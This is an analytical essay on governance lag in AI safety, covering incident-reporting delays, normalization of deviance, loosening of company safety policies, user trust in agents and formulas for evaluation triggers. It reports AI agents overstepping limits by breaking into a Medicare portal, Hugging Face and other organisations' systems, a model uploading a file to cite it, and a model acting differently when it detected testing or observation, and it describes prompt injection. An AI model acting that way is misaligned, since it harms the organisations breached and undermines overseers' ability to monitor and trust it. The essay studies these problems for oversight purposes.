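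| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 3 to 5 days |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | Up to four months |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test | May | By late September | Up to five months |
| An OpenAI model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it | October 2025 | 16 September | About 11 months |

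The Medicare case is the best documented, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from them. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days after that. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening.

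The break-in and the email were 83 days apart, or 84 counting from the American date of one to the Australian date of the other. At METR's fastest doubling time, 88.6 days, capability would have grown by a factor of 1.9 in that time. At a doubling time of 130.8 days, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.6.

Of the time between the break-in and the portal going offline, about 61 percent passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 33 percent before it told the government, and the last 6 percent before the government acted. A rule requiring notice on the day of discovery would have saved at most 29 days. The length of the delay before discovery depended on luck. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the June break-in only when the attack on Hugging Face in July prompted it to review earlier activity.

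The first report was also wrong on one point. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. But OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online. Decision-makers therefore received a more accurate account 18 days after the first warning on 10 September. Anyone timing an incident should record both dates, since the first account may lead people to choose too mild a response. Services Australia had rated the impact as low, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

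Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Services Australia, by contrast, learned of its break-in from OpenAI. A developer that relies on victims to notice harm will hear quickly about attacks on well-monitored systems but may hear nothing about the rest.

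The other delays are less certain. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's breaches back to April, so the delay is shorter for any that came later. The Gemini case comes from a brief mention in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian-language site bzh.life. The article calls the Gemini case the first known one of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, though the first of Anthropic's breaches was earlier.

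### Deciding what counts as an incident

The file upload was one of six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates it to October 2025, when OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data. Financial Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes what seems to be the same case and says OpenAI discovered it on 25 May 2026. If so, OpenAI took around seven months to find it and nearly four more to publish it. OpenAI published the cases it discovered on 9 July and 9 August after 69 and 38 days, respectively.

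The six reports came with rules for future cases, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but sets no fixed time for complex ones. These include cases where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company. The Medicare break-in would probably have been one of them, so the new deadlines would not have covered it. The deadlines also do not shorten the time before an employee notices a problem.

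A company can also decide that an event doesn't need reporting at all. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, but did not disclose this because it did not regard it as a security incident. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months afterwards.

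### Why harm after release is hard to see

In the Medicare case, the agent ran inside OpenAI, which held the records and did not have to ask a customer for them. Developers often lack that advantage. Even so, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the break-in. The evidence is more scattered when customers run a model in their own products.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the obstacles for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025, with more than 200 outside experts and staff from over ten federal agencies. It collects opinions and published findings and does not measure how many days each obstacle adds to the lag, but most obstacles affect an identifiable part of it.

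People are slow to notice harm partly because the correct answers needed to check a model's output often come late, cost a lot or never arrive. Many organisations have not settled what normal performance looks like or how large a deviation should trigger a review. Human reviewers struggle to keep up as use grows, and some models behave better when they detect that someone is watching. Some harm is spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single user could recognise it.

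Tracing what happened is difficult because the developer, the firm hosting the model and the firm selling the product keep separate records, each showing only part of it. Privacy law or a promise to a customer may stop them from sharing their logs, and there is no standard way to identify which agent did what. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may be no central operator to ask, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

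The field has no central body to receive incident reports, and each public database of incidents uses its own criteria. One workshop participant did not know whether to report a model's misbehaviour through the same channel as an ordinary security flaw. A year later, OpenAI emailed a public tip-off inbox, which suggests that the question was still open. Companies also have little incentive to report, and participants complained that incident monitoring relies too heavily on what makes the news.

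Rao and colleagues do not settle how often to monitor, which events should prompt a fresh evaluation or who should act on the results. More frequent monitoring costs money and needs qualified staff, so a company may do less of it for the same reasons that Bova's evaluators drop their hardest tasks.

### Indicators of lag

Public authorities could track their own delays in a similar way. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes indicators for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that sense and act in the physical world. The paper focuses mainly on effects on work, but its measures of reporting and response also apply to other harms.

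Three of the indicators measure how well an authority can monitor deployments: how often companies report, how long after an event the report arrives (reporting latency), and what share of all deployments the reports cover. Response time is measured from a verified signal to a substantive response, meaning one that changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Another indicator measures how long support takes to reach workers and regions that lose out, starting when the effect on wages, hours or employment is measurable.

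Response time can look excellent when reporting is poor. Australian officials took the Medicare portal offline on the day they confirmed the flaw, but that was 88 days after the break-in. The response is much slower under Liu's stricter definition, because the government's task force is reviewing its own procedures and a new legal duty on developers would have to wait for AI legislation that might come in 2027. Liu also warns that an authority may react quickly to the deployments it can see while reports cover only a small share of all deployments.

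Liu also suggests using the indicators to trigger reviews automatically. In a warehouse, for example, a review might start if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10 percent. These thresholds are unvalidated illustrations, and companies might manipulate the figures, so Liu wants outside verification and periodic revision.

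The average delay can look too short even if every company reports honestly, because recent incidents with long delays are still missing from the data. Suppose half of all incidents come to light after one month and half after seven. A company that looks only at incidents from the past six months will find an average delay of one month, when the true average is four. It could avoid this error by using only incidents from at least seven months ago, but would then be measuring how well it monitored its models at that time. A practical compromise is to group incidents by the month they happened and keep updating the older groups as more come to light.

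## How standards loosen after good results

Until reports of harm arrive, a model's record looks better than it is, and people relax their standards in response. Fisheries scientists and a sociologist described this habit decades ago but found different causes for it, so a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

### Fish stocks and rocket seals

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation starts, stocks have fallen further, and the lower level becomes its baseline. In the Gulf of California, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, but few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.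 Evidence of the earlier state often survives, but in a 2001 article excerpted in oook.info's *from Pitcher 2001*, the fisheries scientist Tony Pitcher says that people dismiss accounts of former abundance as anecdotal or methodologically naive, or forget them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance", and her main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket when rubber seals called O-rings failed. The design allowed for no damage to the seals, so when engineers found one partly burned after a flight in 1981, they treated it as an anomaly. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to regard some erosion as an acceptable risk. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated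 the disaster, objected that NASA claimed a safety factor of three because a seal had burned only a third of the way through, even though it was not meant to burn at all. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them.

Vaughan argues that this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. NASA approved each flight in a formal review, and each approval became a precedent for the next. Pauly's scientists had lost sight of the original standard, so better archives might have helped them. NASA still had its standard in writing, but its staff changed their view of how much damage it allowed.

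Investments made after good results can also loosen standards. *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, 1993) describes a ratchet in fisheries whose catches vary from year to year. A run of good years encourages people to buy boats and build processing plants. When conditions return to normal, there are too many boats, but jobs and loans depend on them, so the industry asks the government for help and usually gets subsidies. The extra boats keep fishing, and the next good run adds more. Similarly, after several trouble-free releases, an AI company could build data centres and sign up customers on the assumption that the next model will also launch on time. A delay that would once have cost it little would then put those investments at risk.

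Ludwig and colleagues add that natural variation hides the early effects of overfishing, so people cannot detect overfishing until it is severe and often irreversible. Peru's anchoveta catch fell from 10 million tonnes to almost nothing within a few years, and scientists still disagreed about how much of the collapse fishing had caused. Late detection encourages drift because people see the benefits of a looser standard well before the damage.

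### Comparing with the last release or with a rival

A company that compares each model only with its predecessor makes the same mistake as Pauly's scientists, but much faster, because frontier developers release new models every few months and a scientific career lasts decades. In the earlier example, four releases raised risk to 2.44 times its original level, and those releases could all happen within about a year.

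A company can loosen its standards in response to rivals even if its own models haven't changed. Rodriguez recounts that in 2025 OpenAI updated its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The clause only permits looser requirements, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard.

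The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks because OpenAI would measure from a level that the competitor's release had already raised. Suppose one company's careless release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1 percent to 3 percent, and a similar release by a second company would raise it to 3.3 percent. The second company can truthfully say that it adds only a tenth to the existing risk. If three more companies reason the same way and each adds another tenth, the chance reaches 4.4 percent, more than four times the original, even though each of the four added little by its own measure. The requirement to stay ahead of the competitor on safety does set a minimum standard, but that minimum depends on the least careful developer.

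A careless rival may give OpenAI grounds to loosen its safeguards, but Anthropic's current policy requires the company to tighten its own when rivals are careful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever others do, alongside stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to keeping in line with the stricter ones when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

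### Rewriting a commitment as it begins to bind

Anthropic's earlier policies did not depend on rivals in this way. The first, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The wording was softer than many people remember. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when scaling outstrips safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

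Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that it could not tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The second reason was that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at higher levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's finding that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

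Company representatives also stressed competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argues the point more carefully in the policy. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. However, Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

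These are reasons to think that pausing alone would have more drawbacks or achieve less, but they aren't evidence that a model above a threshold would be less dangerous than Anthropic believed in 2023. Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold could equally justify pausing earlier, and in doubtful cases Anthropic did apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Ludwig and colleagues, who expect scientists never to agree about fisheries, similarly recommend acting before there is consensus and favoring reversible actions. The argument about competition is stronger, since a pause that merely hands the lead to a less careful company might well increase the danger. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and it made the commitment anyway.

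Even so, the change is not baseline drift in the sense used here, because Anthropic made an explicit decision and published its reasons. It could have made a less visible change by keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit. That would have been closer to what happened at NASA, where the rule remained on paper.

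People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, says the policy had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers didn't keep to similar ones, but that it had been easy to get the impression the company was binding itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it did break them, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

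Anthropic's own account leaves it unclear whether the condition for dropping the commitment had been met. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. But a company can adopt a framework without adhering to it, so the old wording does not settle the question. Anyone who relied on the commitment should at least have treated it as conditional. A better-drafted condition would have named the relevant companies and described what they had to do, or fail to do, before Anthropic could withdraw.

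### Giving agents more freedom

Users can also loosen their standards gradually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including interactions in Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions have all actions approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to over 40 percent.

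Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may not simply be lowering their guard. They interrupt about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more cautious about the same figures, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

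A rough calculation helps to judge between them. It assumes that every session has the same number of turns and, generously, that the user checked every turn outside the fully automatic sessions.

| Out of 100 turns | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| In fully automatic sessions | 20 | 40 |
| Interrupted by the user | 5 | 9 |
| Neither approved nor interrupted | 15 to 20 | 31 to 40 |

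The last row gives ranges because Anthropic does not report how many interruptions occur in automatic sessions. If interruptions are spread evenly, turns with no recorded human check rise from 19 to 36, so the extra interruptions make up for only a small part of the lost approvals. Some users no doubt watch closely without interrupting, which the data don't capture. But many interruptions have little to do with oversight. In 32 percent of cases people gave missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

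It is also uncertain how much of the change is due to experience. Anthropic points out that new users start with manual approval switched on, so some may be changing a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. The figures on approvals and interruptions cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February was averaging about five a day or more. These heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

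Other figures in the study suggest that some of the trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude Code's freedom also grew while the model stayed the same. The longest turns (the top one in a thousand) rose smoothly from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 in early January, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast.

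Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the freedom models could handle and the freedom people give them. Part of that gap may be a sensible allowance for rare failures that an ordinary session would not reveal, though the term makes it sound like waste. Anthropic opposes requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. That is plausible for software, where people can test the result before they use it. But in medicine or law, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, and a long run of sessions without complaints may only mean that nobody checked.

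### Living with a known weakness

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published by Embrace The Red in December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. His main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for a model to follow. Developers know about this weakness but can't fully fix it. Rehberger argues that they should therefore treat everything a model produces as untrusted and put checks between its output and any action. Instead, more and more products let the model act directly. Usually nothing bad happens, so companies drop a safeguard or skip a human review. They intend each shortcut to be temporary, but stop questioning it if the product keeps working.

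In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes serious economic harm that makes the news. A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety here than it was for the shuttle, because attackers deliberately look for weak software, while the cold weather that exposed the shuttle's weak seals came by chance. Past systems were safe partly because there was little to steal, and attackers have more reason to try once agents can move money or read private files.

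Rehberger argues from examples and does not measure how many companies have become less careful. A company may also have good reasons to accept a known weakness. Airlines accept that engines sometimes fail, but they use planes with more than one and know what to do if one fails. Rehberger notes that companies promote agents while warning customers that those agents might compromise their computers. The warning shows that these companies know of the weakness, but unlike airlines, they leave the customer to deal with it.

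Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The outside testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had not ignored the danger, since it had earlier paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. But releasing a model without knowing whether it is safe shifts the burden of proof from those who say it is safe to those who say it is not. A similar shift happened on the eve of the Challenger launch, when engineers found themselves having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe to fly. If the testers' uncertainty is not enough to stop one release, it will be harder to argue that it should stop the next.

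### When loosening is learning

A standard that never changes can also be wrong. People set their first limits when they know least, and some of those limits will turn out to be too strict. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by doing, where scaling up a technology reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, where time alone does. They write that in hindsight the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers.

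The point about learning is the stronger of the two. In 2023 nobody knew whether a company could block dangerous questions about biology at a bearable cost. Anthropic has since done so with filters that screen users' questions and models' answers. It could not have learned as much from weaker models that posed no such danger. Amodei made a similar case against early calls for a pause.

The point about harm is weaker. Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper is dated 2 June 2026. By then, models from Anthropic and Google had already broken into other organisations' systems during tests, but neither company had disclosed it, so the economists could not have known. People can dispute whether those break-ins amount to significant harm, but the public record in early June understated what had happened. A good outcome also does not show that a risk was small, as the shuttle flights before Challenger demonstrate.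 Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves prefer a limit that changes as evidence arrives.

Assessments can also become stricter. Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low" when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and as "low" when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If its standard for "very low" had loosened between the two releases, the newer model would probably have kept that rating. The change is therefore some evidence against drift in how Anthropic describes risk, but much weaker evidence about how much risk it will accept, because it released both models. Without numbers for the two labels, outsiders also can't tell how far the risk rose, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would hold a model back.

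### Telling learning from drift

Learning and drift can lead to the same new threshold, so the threshold alone does not show which one caused it. Four precautions make the cause easier to identify.

A company can keep one old model as a fixed reference, with a record of the safeguards and permissions it had, and compare every new release with both that model and the previous release. Suppose the company in the earlier example must make an explicit decision before accepting more than 1.5 times the reference model's risk. Its second release, at 1.56 times, would trigger that decision, although it is only 25 percent riskier than the first. The company has to retest the old model whenever it changes its tests. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell sharply, so anyone who compared newer models' results with the old figures would have underestimated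 the gain. If attackers or defences change so much that the reference is no longer useful, the company can choose another, but it should publish comparisons with both for a while.

Before a test, a company can write down which results would lead it to loosen a safeguard, tighten one, or change nothing. If it would release the model whatever the result, the test has no bearing on the decision. If NASA had set a limit on seal erosion in the Space Shuttle's boosters in 1981, when any erosion was still alarming, that limit would have been harder to explain away after several safe flights. For agents, a company might decide in advance that users may switch off approvals for a type of task once reviewers have checked a stated number of sessions and found no serious errors. How many sessions are enough is a statistical question. Some results will surprise everyone, and the company may then have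 to work out its reasons afterwards, but it should say that it did.

Each entry in a log of threshold changes records the old threshold, the new one, who approved the change and why. If new evidence were equally likely to push thresholds up or down, the chance that eight changes in a row would all loosen them would be 1 in 256. Such a run would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove that standards had slipped, because limits set cautiously when little was known should loosen more often than they tighten as people learn more. The log also has to include exceptions and new interpretations, since NASA's standard slipped without a change to its wording. Anthropic's policy has a changelog covering five versions since 2023, and the company keeps its old safety roadmaps online. It also says it will try not to make its goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. Outsiders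 can check whether a goal has changed, but they need the recorded reason to judge whether Anthropic kept to that commitment.

As Rodriguez complains, each AI company sets its own limits, grades its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes. Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports, with few or no redactions, and publish their assessment only in certain circumstances. In February, Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require this. The requirement is meant to apply by the time a model can compress two years of AI progress into one, a threshold already within METR's range of estimates for Anthropic. Reviewers' standards can also loosen if they compare each report only with the previous one, so they should have the reference model's results and the full log.

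Who picks the reviewers also matters. When California's scientists recommended an annual limit on the sardine catch, Ludwig and colleagues recall, the fishing industry found other scientists willing to say that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible. The fishery later collapsed. Anthropic appoints its own reviewers and promises to choose candid ones without major conflicts of interest. Even so, a reviewer chosen by a regulator or another independent body would have less to lose by reporting that a standard had slipped.

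## Setting the safety margin and the interval between checks

A reviewer can hold a company to its standard only if the company has said which test result would make it act. Acting at the capability threshold would be too late, because the model keeps improving between checks and while staff analyse the results. The company therefore needs a lower trigger level, and the gap between the trigger and the threshold is its safety margin. The margin it needs depends on how often it checks, how long results take to reach decision-makers and how fast the model improves.

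### Calculating the trigger

In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger and the company carries on. The next check comes one full interval later, and decision-makers can act on its result only after the lag. (The lag here runs from the day of the check, since the interval already covers the wait for it.) During that time capability grows by a factor of 2^((interval + lag) / doubling time). To keep it from passing the threshold before anyone can act, the company needs

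trigger = threshold / 2^((interval + lag) / doubling time)

The trigger is the level the company expects its model to have reached when the threshold is still one check interval plus one monitoring lag away.

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. The company checks every 90 days and can act 60 days after each check, so the model's time horizon may grow for 150 days before anyone can respond. The table gives the trigger in hours for METR's three doubling times, rounded to whole days, and shows how the trigger changes with the company's schedule.

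| Interval + lag | Doubling in 89 days | Doubling in 131 days | Doubling in 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 + 60 days | 50 | 72 | 94 |
| 30 + 60 days | 79 | 99 | 116 |
| 90 + 30 days | 63 | 85 | 105 |
| 30 + 30 days | 100 | 116 | 129 |
| 180 + 60 days | 25 | 45 | 68 |

Only the sum of the interval and the lag matters, so the company should shorten whichever is cheaper to shorten. Each day cut from the total lets the model develop for one more day before setting off the trigger, whatever the doubling time. Moving from quarterly to monthly checks gives the model 60 more days. But frequent checks cannot make up for slow analysis. With a 60-day lag and the fastest growth, even daily checks would leave the trigger at about 100 hours.

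The formula assumes that the company can stop the growth, or switch on stronger safeguards, as soon as it has the result. If it needs another 30 days to do so, the exponent should include those days too, and the 50-hour trigger falls to 39 hours.

It also guards against the worst case, which is uncommon. A model is as likely to pass the trigger late in an interval as early, so on average the company could act after 105 days, with the model at about 113 hours. A company could plan for the average case and set a higher trigger, but its model would then cross the threshold undetected in some cycles.

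### Adding measurement error

Real test results are far from exact, unlike the one in the example so far. METR's estimate for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an upper limit of 55 hours. The upper limit is 3.4 times the estimate. At the fastest growth rate, an increase of that size takes about five months, slightly longer than the 150 days the example allows for the interval and lag together.

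A simple correction is to compare the upper limit of the estimate with the trigger. At 55 hours, Mythos Preview would have set off the 50-hour trigger but not the 72-hour or 94-hour ones. Anyone using only the 16-hour estimate would have continued under all three. Dividing the trigger by 3.4 has the same effect, and lowers the 50-hour trigger to about 14 hours.

Better measurement can therefore help more than checking more often. If harder test tasks narrowed the gap from a factor of 3.4 to 1.5, the corrected trigger would rise from 14 hours to 33. That rise equals about 106 days of growth, compared with the 60 days gained by checking monthly.

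A statistical interval doesn't cover every source of error in a test. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, according to a passage quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An Anthropic employee who commented on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called the shortfall significant, but said the models were far enough below the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low. A margin is meant to absorb errors like this one, which could have hidden a crossing if the models had been close to a threshold.

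Wide margins can cause false alarms as well as delay. METR wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that nobody can be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. A company that keeps stopping for nothing will be tempted to move the trigger. Under a sensible procedure in the first version of Anthropic's policy, if a test proved too cautious and the model was not close to being dangerous, Anthropic would build new tests and update the published policy before it continued training.

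### When the formula fails

The formula assumes steady growth at a known rate. Suppose the company plans on a doubling time of 131 days and sets its trigger at 72 hours, but AI assistance has already cut the true doubling time to 69 days. A model just under the trigger at one check would pass the 160-hour threshold 79 days later, before the next check had begun. By the time anyone could act, its horizon would be 326 hours, about twice the threshold.

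A jump in capability can do the same in a day. The 50-hour trigger leaves room for growth by a factor of 3.2. If a model is at 45 hours and its successor is four times as capable, the successor starts at 180 hours. Checking more often helps only if some of the checks take place during training or on smaller versions of the model. While its biggest run was on hold in the summer of 2026, OpenAI trained and tested at smaller scale first, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

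If a test saturates below the trigger, a company cannot use it to tell when a model has reached the trigger. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used for Mythos, so no company could tell from that set whether a model was at 50 hours or 72. A company could set the trigger at 16 hours instead, where the test still works. But at the fastest rate, it would then act 296 days before the model was due to reach the threshold, when 150 days would have been enough. It would lose nearly five months of development because the test lacked harder tasks.

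### Checking by computation or by calendar

A company can time its checks by the date, by how much its models have grown, or by both. Anthropic chose both in its first policy, in September 2023, committing to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It set its tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the trigger and the level of real concern.

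As in the formula above, a model that narrowly passes one check can grow fourfold before the next, which leaves 6 / 4, or 1.5 times, for further growth while the testers work. The current policy gives an illustrative rate of progress in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, with computation and algorithmic efficiency each tripling. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 230 days, and the remaining 1.5 times gives testers 67 days. If progress were twice as fast, checks would come every 115 days without a change to the rule, but testers would have only 34 days to finish.

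Checks scheduled by calendar do not adjust to the pace of scaling. On a training run that uses the same number of chips throughout, the total computation spent grows tenfold between day 10 and day 100. All of that growth could happen between two checks 90 days apart. If checks were instead required each time the total grew fourfold, a check on day 10 would be followed by one on day 40.

However, a rule based on computation can miss gains from better tools, prompts or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). METR counts such gains as scaling, and they have become more important. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". Anthropic kept a calendar limit for these gains because it had no good way to measure them. It also described how to measure effective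 compute as an open research question.

Running a check when either a time limit or a limit on performance growth is reached covers more cases than using one limit alone. According to METR, the South Korean internet company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold.

### How the companies changed their clauses

Naver's fixed numbers are now unusual. METR found that nine of the twelve safety policies published by December 2025 addressed when to test, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have dropped or loosened their original numbers.

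| Developer and date | When a check or report falls due |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every 3 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | At 4x in effective compute, or after 6 months of accumulated improvements to existing models |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A published risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for some models |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every 2x in effective compute during training |
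| OpenAI, April 2025 | For each frontier model it plans to release and certain other systems, with no fixed multiple or interval |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6x in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | At a new model's first release, then after material gains, with no fixed multiple or interval |

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. It said the extra days had produced better tests. Its first change was to extend the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

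Capability grows by only about 2 percent in three days even at the fastest rate, so the breach itself hardly mattered. The extension mattered far more, because another 90 days lets capability grow by a further factor of 1.4 at a doubling time of 196 days, or 2.0 at 89 days. Unhurried tests would have to reduce the measurement error by the same factor to leave the company as safe as before. They may well have done so at the slower pace, when testers were still missing basic techniques, but it would be much harder at the pace of 2026.

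Anthropic conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. The 2024 policy called instead for informal forecasts of how test results would change before the next full assessment. It also let the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, allow less than a fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold. Anthropic wanted testing and the resulting decision to take about a month, which would barely fit into the 34 days of the faster case above.

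Critics noticed that the wording had also loosened. The policy promised to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. A critic quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* would have preferred a commitment to do a full assessment at least every six months. The Anthropic employee disputed the objection. Outsiders could have verified a six-month commitment more easily, because "routinely" sets no deadline.

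Version 3.0, which also removed the commitment to pause, replaced the testing schedule with a publishing schedule. GovAI says the new Risk Reports go further than the documents that accompany each model, because they assess the overall level of risk. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days earlier. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and also within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed.

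These reports give outsiders more information than the old clauses did, but they arrive slowly. Someone who relied on them alone could wait 180 days for a report that was already 30 days out of date. With a threshold of 160 hours, that person would have to set the trigger at 31 hours for the fastest rate, or 53 hours for a doubling time of 131 days. Anthropic's staff see results much sooner, and the extra analyses should help outsiders when a model stands out. But the 30 days for an internal model begin only when Anthropic determines that the model is riskier, and the policy's timing rules set no deadline for that determination.

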